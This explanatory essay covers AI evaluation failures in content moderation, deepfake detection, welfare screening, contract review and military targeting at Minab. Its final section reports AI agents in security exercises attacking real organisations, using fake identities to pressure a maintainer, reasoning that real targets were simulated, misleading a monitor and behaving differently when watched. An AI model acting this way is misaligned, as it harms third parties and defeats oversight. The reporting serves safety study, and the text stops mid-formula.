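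In 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven commercial systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences and found that the systems often rated the same sentence very differently. A platform that picks one of these systems is therefore to some extent choosing a speech policy, even if its managers don't realise it.

### Deepfakes in real circulation

Testing a deepfake detector should be easier, because whether software generated or altered a video is a question of fact. But most early test sets consisted of fakes that researchers had made themselves. Nuria Chandra and colleagues instead collected material that people had shared or reported as suspicious in 2024. Their test set, Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

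The researchers scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of about 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The researchers estimated that human forensic analysts are about 90% accurate.

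Further training on part of the new collection made the open-source detectors better at catching fakes from 2024, but the improvement may not carry over to later ones, since the people who make fakes keep changing their tools. *Fit for Purpose?*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested detectors on political deepfakes that had spread on social media since 2018. Paid detectors beat free ones, but all of them had trouble with these deepfakes, and simple edits could fool them, particularly on video. Newer detectors had therefore not closed the gap as of late 2025.

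Even with a detector that identified every deepfake correctly, moderators would often still have to judge whether a post misleads people. A deepfake parody may deceive nobody, and a genuine video of an old riot can mislead thousands if someone captions it as today's news.

### Sorting questions to the prime minister

Public agencies also use AI to sort documents, often without deciding anything about a particular person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The study used eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included worked examples. 24.3% of the questions received different topics depending on the set-up, although every set-up matched the human labels in 68.2% to 70.3% of cases. A manager comparing only those scores would have thought the set-ups interchangeable.

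On 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same label and the human coder chose a different one. Their agreement doesn't show whether the model repeated a mistake, the human coder made one, or the question fits two topics. A question about nurses' pay, for example, could be filed under health or employment.

Yorke then kept only the questions on which all eight agreed. This raised one set-up's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels, so an agency could improve its reported score by leaving out the hard cases. The overall ranking of topics was more stable, with the same five on top, though the two largest swapped places in three set-ups. The UK and EU requirements that Yorke reviewed call for testing but leave important choices of measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

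### Amsterdam's welfare model

The stakes for individuals were higher in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check, trained on historical data, to decide which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes how the model gave each application a risk score based on municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income and earlier claims. The Dutch government's algorithm register, Overheid.nl, lists 15 data points and records that an employee checked the applications the model picked out.

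The city took more care than most. It consulted outsiders, chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and tested for bias before using it. The first version wrongly flagged migrants and men too often. Developers reweighted the training data, counting some past cases more heavily than others, and the bias shrank on past data. The register entry presented the city's bias analysis as one of the pilot's advantages.

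The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over about three months in 2023. The model was now biased against different groups, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often, as The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* also notes. MIT Technology Review, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reported that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city scrapped the model. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) confirms that the city revised the model, piloted it and then cancelled it.

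A correction can fail in this way even if nothing in the model changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly flags 30% of honest applicants with irregular pay and 5% of those with steady pay. In the past files, 20% of both men and women had irregular pay, so the model wrongly flagged 10% of each:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

If 40% of the women who apply during the pilot have irregular pay, the figure for women rises to 15%, while the figure for men stays at 10%. The gap appears because the developers balanced the model for a different mix of applicants.

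Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam. Past investigations may also have been a poor guide, because they covered people whom staff already had some reason to investigate. With so few applications, chance may have played a part too. Whatever the cause, the pilot revealed a problem that the tests on past data had missed, before the city used the model on every applicant.

Paul de Koning, a consultant to the city, saw Smart Check as a step towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, saw a threat to claimants' rights that no technical adjustment could remove (Rainforest Journalism Fund). De Zwart objected to scoring welfare applicants for suspicion at all, even if the error rates were fairer.

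### The veterans' contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs had far less time to test. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), finished a first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly cancel them.

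ProPublica obtained the tool's code and instructions. The tool ran a language model twice on each contract, once to extract details such as its value and once to decide whether it was "munchable". Each time, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department already had under contract.

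The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands and accurate figures were available in a public database. It recorded every field for one contract as "not found" but still labelled it "munchable", on the assumption that the services were administrative. That contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as "critical safety devices".

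Giving the model the full text would have helped with the ceiling lifts but not with every error. Lavingia had told it to flag anything that did not directly support patient care, without explaining what a hospital needs to provide that care. The model therefore flagged internet service for the department's offices. It also flagged more than 500 contracts because it classed the work as easy for staff to do themselves, although the department had a hiring freeze. ProPublica also found that every clarification Lavingia and colleagues had added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had missed, not ones it had flagged by mistake, so the revisions pushed it towards flagging more.

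Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that department staff had corrected the wrong values and that he knew others would vet the list. The department defended the review as "commonsense" and said its employees check a contract several times before cancelling it (ProPublica).

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had cancelled about 600 by the time GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the case. ProPublica matched at least two dozen cancelled contracts to the flagged list, but these figures do not show that the tool caused all 600 cancellations. Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancellations and said the department's lists were incomplete and contained significant errors (ProPublica). Without a full list, nobody outside the department can compare what the tool flagged with what the reviewers decided.

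## Target identification in military operations

The public knows even less about military targeting than about the veterans' contracts. The Pentagon keeps secret how many of its strikes have used AI, as Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties. Most of what the public knows about Project Maven, the main US program, comes from officials' remarks, journalists' sources and the aftermath of strikes that killed civilians.

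### What Project Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, mainly because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

Maven's original function is image recognition. Contractors train models on huge quantities of pictures and video from drones, satellites and other sensors, and the models then mark vehicles, people and other objects in new footage. The second function is fusion. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows drone video, radar, satellite images and text on one display. The third is recommendation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system can suggest targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the fuel and munitions required. Staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging,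 which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. A person still decides, so Maven is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon.

A buyer learns little about the other jobs from a test of one. For example, the recognition models might label every truck in a video correctly while the recommendations rely on a ten-year-old record of who owns the trucks.

Accounts differ on what language models add to target identification. According to Albergotti, Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarized documents for Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. These accounts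 may differ only in when they count a point of interest as a target. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials have confirmed that the Pentagon relied on Maven in that campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

### Accuracy figures from 2021 and 2024

The best-known figures on Maven's image recognition are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models are at least two years old and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so these figures don't show how well current models perform. The drop in bad weather is still a useful example of covariate shift, because weather changes how an object looks but not its correct label.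 A fair comparison would also need the analysts' accuracy in the same conditions.

Even the 2024 figures don't show that Maven made analysts worse. Suppose both percentages are the share of real objects found. If Maven and the analysts missed objects independently of each other, together they would find

1 − (0.16 × 0.40) = 93.6%

If Maven found only objects that the analysts also found, the total would stay at 84%. The actual total was probably in between, since fog and camouflage hinder both Maven and the analysts. Their false alarms would also add up, and the percentages don't include those.

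Target recognition software can be wrong without giving any sign of it. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force program whose developers trained it on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. He was speaking at a public event and gave no sample size, so the 25% is only a rough figure. But if the confidence scores were as high as he said, a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a human would have sent very few.

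### The school at Minab

The deadliest known targeting error of the Iran war had a different cause. On the morning of February 28, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October, so reconstructions depend on satellite images, video, anonymous officials, and interviews with people in contact with the families.

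The school building once belonged to a neighboring base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's military. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Amnesty International (2026) reports that images from December 2025 show people in front of the building and what looks like fresh paint on its walls and grounds.

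The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, says a US intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. A US official similarly told AP (2026) that one analyst identified the school as early as seven years ago, but the people who develop targets did not know.

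The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Secretary Hegseth cut the office.

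In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had also bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike (Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The alerts were built into the platform that staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

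Two kinds of failure described at the start occurred here. The database did not record that the building was a school, and a database link could have supplied that information. Commanders could see that the entry was old but reportedly disregarded this, a failure that a link would not have fixed.

When the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One father told a neighbor that he had left with his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. AP's analysis of satellite images shows that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

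A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of "indiscriminate attacks" and reports that a State Department official said the administration did not find the report credible. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) quotes a different charge, "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

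Counts of the dead also differ:

| Who counted | Killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian officials, in Yeung | at least 156, including 120 children |
| Amnesty International | 156, including over 120 children |
| UN mission, in EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars, in AP | 157 to 168 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182, including 168 children |

Airwars named 157 victims, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, which makes 157 the firmest minimum. Iran's government restricted reporters and used the victims in its propaganda, and some bodies were too badly damaged to recognize.

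In March, a US official confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation appeared to point to a US strike. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but in July he conceded that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible".

### Whether AI contributed

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error was probably a common human one. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, agreed. They said the base would have been a "deliberate target", which planners select in advance, and had probably been on a list the United States has compiled over decades. The military has instead used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites earlier disasters, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in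 Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people two years before Maven existed.

The main evidence for AI's involvement came in October from a Bloomberg investigation, which EconoTimes summarizes. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike, and David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision.

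Both accounts can be true. People and old databases produced the wrong label, and Maven passed it on with a recommendation. The military might well have hit the school without Maven, since the site was probably already on the list and earlier, slower reviews had not corrected the entry. But a list that once took hours to prepare now took minutes, and the military hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by The Decoder. A recommendation from a modern system may also have made an old entry look recently checked.

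The Pentagon has not disclosed what the reviewers saw on their screens or how long they spent on each target, and the weight to give each factor depends on both. The anonymous sources may also have reasons to shift blame. An officer who approved the target has an interest in blaming the software, and someone who runs the software in blaming the database. The claim that AI played no part has looked weaker since October than it did in March, but there is little evidence that AI caused the strike.

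### Why tests on images would not have revealed the error

Minab is a case of concept shift. The correct answer to "is this a military building?" changed, but the database entry did not. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's recommendation drew on that entry, so the system's ability to recognize objects in images hardly mattered, and improving it would not have helped.

An accuracy test could have rewarded the error. Suppose testers take 1,000 buildings from the target database and use its labels as the right answers, not knowing that ten of the buildings have become schools. A model that repeats the database scores 100%, while a model that labels every building correctly, including the ten schools, scores 99%, so the testers would choose the first model. To find the fault, they would need new labels from a source other than the database.

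The satellite images contained clues, including the wall, the separate entrance and the paint, so a monitor could in principle have detected the change. According to Albergotti's military sources, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for computer vision to compare images of the site over time. It isn't known whether anyone did. Comparing images over time is a different task from naming the objects in one image, and a high score on naming objects does not establish that a system can make the comparison or that anyone will request it.

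The simplest check needs no image at all, only the date of the entry. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of listed buildings change use each year. After ten years without an update, the share of wrong entries would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

That is about 96 buildings on a list of 1,000 targets. The real rate may be much lower for a missile silo and higher for an office block. The Pentagon could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of old entries. RAND's advice to the Air Force on measuring how fast data decay was written with malware in mind, but it would apply equally well to a target list.

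### Barisha and Somalia

Maven's image recognition appears to have worked in a 2019 strike that Shabibi describes. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching the video had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the result.

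Maven's role in the attack became public only this year, in a book on the program by the journalist Katrina Manson. If her account is right, a test of object recognition would count this detection as a success because there was a vehicle. But it mattered who was in the vehicle, and the models do not identify occupants. A more sensitive detector gives a commander more objects to judge. If the commander tends to treat an unexplained vehicle near a raid as hostile, better detection can lead to more civilian deaths.

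Shabibi also examines Somalia, where a US special forces base received Maven's models in December 2017 after contractors had trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The article's headline says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", but its subheading is more cautious, saying that there is no evidence AI reduced harm.

The cautious claim is better because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from an earlier requirement of near-certainty that no civilian would be hurt. That autumn the administration also loosened the rules on whom the military could target outside declared war zones. By the military's count, strikes then rose from about 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably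 have killed more civilians even without Maven.

Dividing deaths by strikes accounts for a change in the number of strikes, but not for a change in the rules governing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 strikes killed 4 civilians before a new system arrived and 50 strikes killed 15 afterwards. Deaths nearly quadrupled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.4 to 0.3. Critics and supporters could each cite one of these changes, but neither change separates the effect of the system from the effect of the rules. A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military can do this, because only it knows which strikes used Maven.

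### Evidence that AI assistance reduces harm

Most of the evidence that AI makes targeting safer is indirect, and the best of it comes from Minab. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the error there, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target entry with public sources such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. This check is easy to run and would very likely have caught the error.

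Checking targets against public maps would need some care, because an enemy who learns that the software relies on them can list a command post as a school. A mismatch should therefore prompt a closer look, not automatically remove the target. Claude was already part of Maven in February and could summarize documents quickly, but nobody seems to have used it to look for reasons why a target might be wrong.

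In 2022 Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a US research organization, used the causes of past civilian harm to identify where AI might help, for instance by alerting operators to people or protected buildings they had overlooked. At Barisha, Maven detected something that people had missed, which supports part of this argument. The same ability could detect a child walking towards a building before a strike. But these are proposals, and nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that strikes planned with AI kill fewer civilians than similar strikes planned without it.

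The best-documented benefit is speed. Emelia Probasco reported in a 2024 case study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders could use the saved labor to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets. If AI halved the errors per strike but the military tripled its strikes, total errors would rise by 50%. Albergotti thinks autonomous systems may prove safer overall but also warns of "deadly errors at scale".

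Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He described targeting as a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely fill the jobs. If that is still true, the military may have too few skilled people to check intelligence, even though faster software leaves time to do it.

### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support systems

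The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. OpenAI's published terms with the Pentagon from February 2026 still cite the 2023 version. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it divides weapons according to who selects the target:

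- Autonomous weapons, which the directive defines much as the ICRC does, mostly need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.
- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It is exempt from the senior review but still has to pass realistic tests.

Critics say the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out systems like Maven. In the Minab strike, as journalists have reconstructed it, software recommended a site, people approved it, and a cruise missile flew there. Neither Maven nor the missile met the definition, because Maven did not fire anything and the missile did not choose its target. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the software still had considerable influence on which building the missile hit.

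The gap is somewhat narrower than critics sometimes suggest, because the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes functions much like Maven's, such as "cueing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing targets. But the definition covers these functions as part of a weapon system, and Maven is planning software that can pass targets to many different weapons. Even if the Pentagon treated Maven as part of a weapon, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior approval.

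The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whatever software they use. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab as a failure to take all feasible precautions. On this argument, the duty to verify targets already existed, and another directive would add little if commanders were willing to bypass warnings.

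But a duty to verify doesn't specify how to test the software that proposes targets, how old a record may be, or how many targets one reviewer may approve in an hour. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Extending the directive's testing requirements to decision-support systems would help only if the tests covered the databases as well as the software. A rule that blocked any target with an expired record until someone rechecked the record would address the Minab failure more directly, as long as commanders could not waive the rule to save time.

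## Whether AI agents can tell a real situation from a test

In the Minab case, commanders reportedly had warnings that their information was old and went ahead anyway. In 2026 several AI agents similarly continued with attacks despite signs that their targets were real. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Early on, it has to judge correctly whether its actions have real effects. An agent can safely delete entries from a practice copy of a voter register, but the same command on the live register would remove real voters.

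The attacks happened during security exercises, in which testers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into an invented company's computers. Whether an attack is acceptable in these exercises depends on whose computer it reaches. The evidence about these failures is much better than the evidence about the strike on the school, because the testers had full records of what the agents did and wrote and could run the same models again.

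### Exercises that were online by mistake

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents involving Claude models. Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model could attack.

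| Model | What it did | How it described the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | A simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system | A replica of the internet, until it recognized a real company's name |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company and altered its records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
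| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an unrelated organization's machine | Part of the exercise |

The 15 systems apparently belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. The public repository removed the package within an hour, but Mythos 5 still got into one firm's live database. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

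In July the company described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly called the internet around them a simulation, and the company concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed this. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Those statements come from the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before each action. It often helps explain the action, but it can omit or misstate the causes.

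### Rerunning an incident with different evidence

To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic used a method called resampling:

1. Cut the record of a run at a chosen point, for example just before the model commits to a harmful plan.
2. Edit the evidence in the record, for example by adding signs that a website is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times. In the longer reruns another model imitates the outside systems.
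4. Compare how often the model takes the harmful action with and without the edit.

Like Qiu's comparison, this one holds the model fixed and changes only the context. One weakness is that each rerun keeps everything before the cut, including the model's earlier misconduct, so the model may continue misbehaving partly because it has already started.

The table shows what happened when the researchers cut Mythos 5's run just before it committed to publishing the package.

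| Evidence | Wrote that the target might be real | Took actions outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| As in the incident | about 11% | about 45% |
| With stronger signs of reality | 88% | about 45% |

The stronger signs changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead in 22% of reruns.

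A reminder about scope worked well only when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the last message it received limited it to the systems named in its task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed that message. An agent can run for thousands of turns, so an instruction given at the start may have little effect by the end.

Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies answered "real" for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model's chain of thought had clearly labelled only 1% of them as signs of the real internet.

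Some of this gap is reasonable, because the original model's instructions said it was offline and the fresh copies had no such instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions justified odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and that each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulated one. After one output, the odds would still be about 50 to 1 for a simulation. After ten independent outputs, they would be about 10 to 1 for the real internet. Mythos 5 received hundreds of outputs, though they were not independent, since a replica good enough to fake one might fake the rest. But the model's answers moved the wrong way as evidence accumulated. When researchers paused the record at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after it chose its plan,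 and in almost none by the time it published the package.

Its answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

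The researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the chain of thought mentioned a simulation, the tools picked up an internal signal that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### A lucky stop and a missing exit

The internal research model looked more careful. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly deciding that it was a replica, and it stopped when it later recognized a real company. That stop was probably lucky, and the record of it alone could mislead readers into thinking that the model stops when it discovers a real target. When the researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping,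 the model would continue past 100 actions in 57% of runs.

Changing the instructions had much more effect. The model's assigned target had shut down partway through the run, so the model could not finish its task. When the researchers added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding the target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but its command for giving up did not work. Some of the harm therefore came from exercises that a model could not complete or exit.

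### Misreading the situation and disregarding it

Resampling can detect the difference between the chatbot that garbled a polling notice and the targeting program that ignored its own summary. Correcting the mistake should change an agent's behavior if it has misread its situation, but an agent that is disregarding the facts may describe the situation correctly when asked and carry on as before.

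Opus 4.7 had mostly misread its situation. It searched beyond its assigned target and found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It correctly recognized the company as real, but assumed that the company was in scope because the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic tested several corrections:

| Evidence added | Runs in which the model acted on the company's system |
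|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it reading only |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model had already recognized that the company was real, so further proof of this made almost no difference. Its mistake was about permission, and evidence about permission corrected it. The model was still careless, since it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked it who had authorized the attack, it said every time that nobody had.

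Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Its conduct stayed the same while its statements changed, which looks like disregard, but it mostly stopped when the evidence was conclusive. It may have needed to be nearly certain that the situation was real before it would stop. That would still be reckless, because very little is lost by giving up on an exercise, and even a small chance of attacking a stranger should be enough reason to stop.

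Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. This makes it harder to distinguish misreading evidence from disregarding it, because the misreading lets the model continue. The fault is also harder to fix with better information, since the model can explain that away too.

An agent's biased reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of the company's monitors, which reviews records after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's explanations led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the explanations and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

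### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July. According to its *Incident Report*, testers ran a similar exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

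This time the internet connection was deliberate, and nobody had told the agents to stay off it or to avoid deceiving people. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as Anthropic had in its exercises. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the rules. In others, it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

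Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found the conduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. This figure is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless judged the conduct severe.

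### Telling the agent that the target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes how AISI tested whether this error explained the attack. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The original summary repeated the word "persona", presenting the error as fact. AISI first made this wording neutral, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

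Starting from each edited summary, the researchers let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet. They separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, including all 25 with the full set of 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

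Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers also counted preparing for an attack as continuing one, so these counts are higher than counts of completed attacks would be.

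Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In another, it treated the year 2026 as a sign of a fake world, though it really was 2026. Some of its arguments were circular. One was that a fair exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be part of the exercise.

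All the bad arguments the researchers found supported carrying on, and they take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. The pattern suggests this, but somewhat less strongly than it seems to, because the maintainer was real and graders who know the right answer may more readily notice bad arguments for the wrong one. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

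This finding means that questioning an agent may not reveal how it will act. An agent could correctly tell a public agency, every time it is asked, that deleting a live voter record would cause harm, and still delete one in the middle of a long task.

### Why suspicion of a test weakens the test

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. Anthropic ran its own, similar set of scenarios.

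| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | |

Mythos 5 did worst in both sets, and Anthropic's later models did much better. The percentages differ so much partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct, including faking an identity, and because its automated tester tried to provoke the models. Neither column is an estimate of how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use.

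A model that treats its situation as a possible test may attack more freely than it would in a real situation if it infers that nothing around it is real, and the test then overstates the danger. It may instead behave better than usual if it infers that someone is judging its conduct, in which case the test understates the danger.

The second error can hide a great deal. Let s be the share of test runs in which a model suspects that someone is judging it, a its rate of misconduct in those runs, and b its rate in the others. Then

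measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

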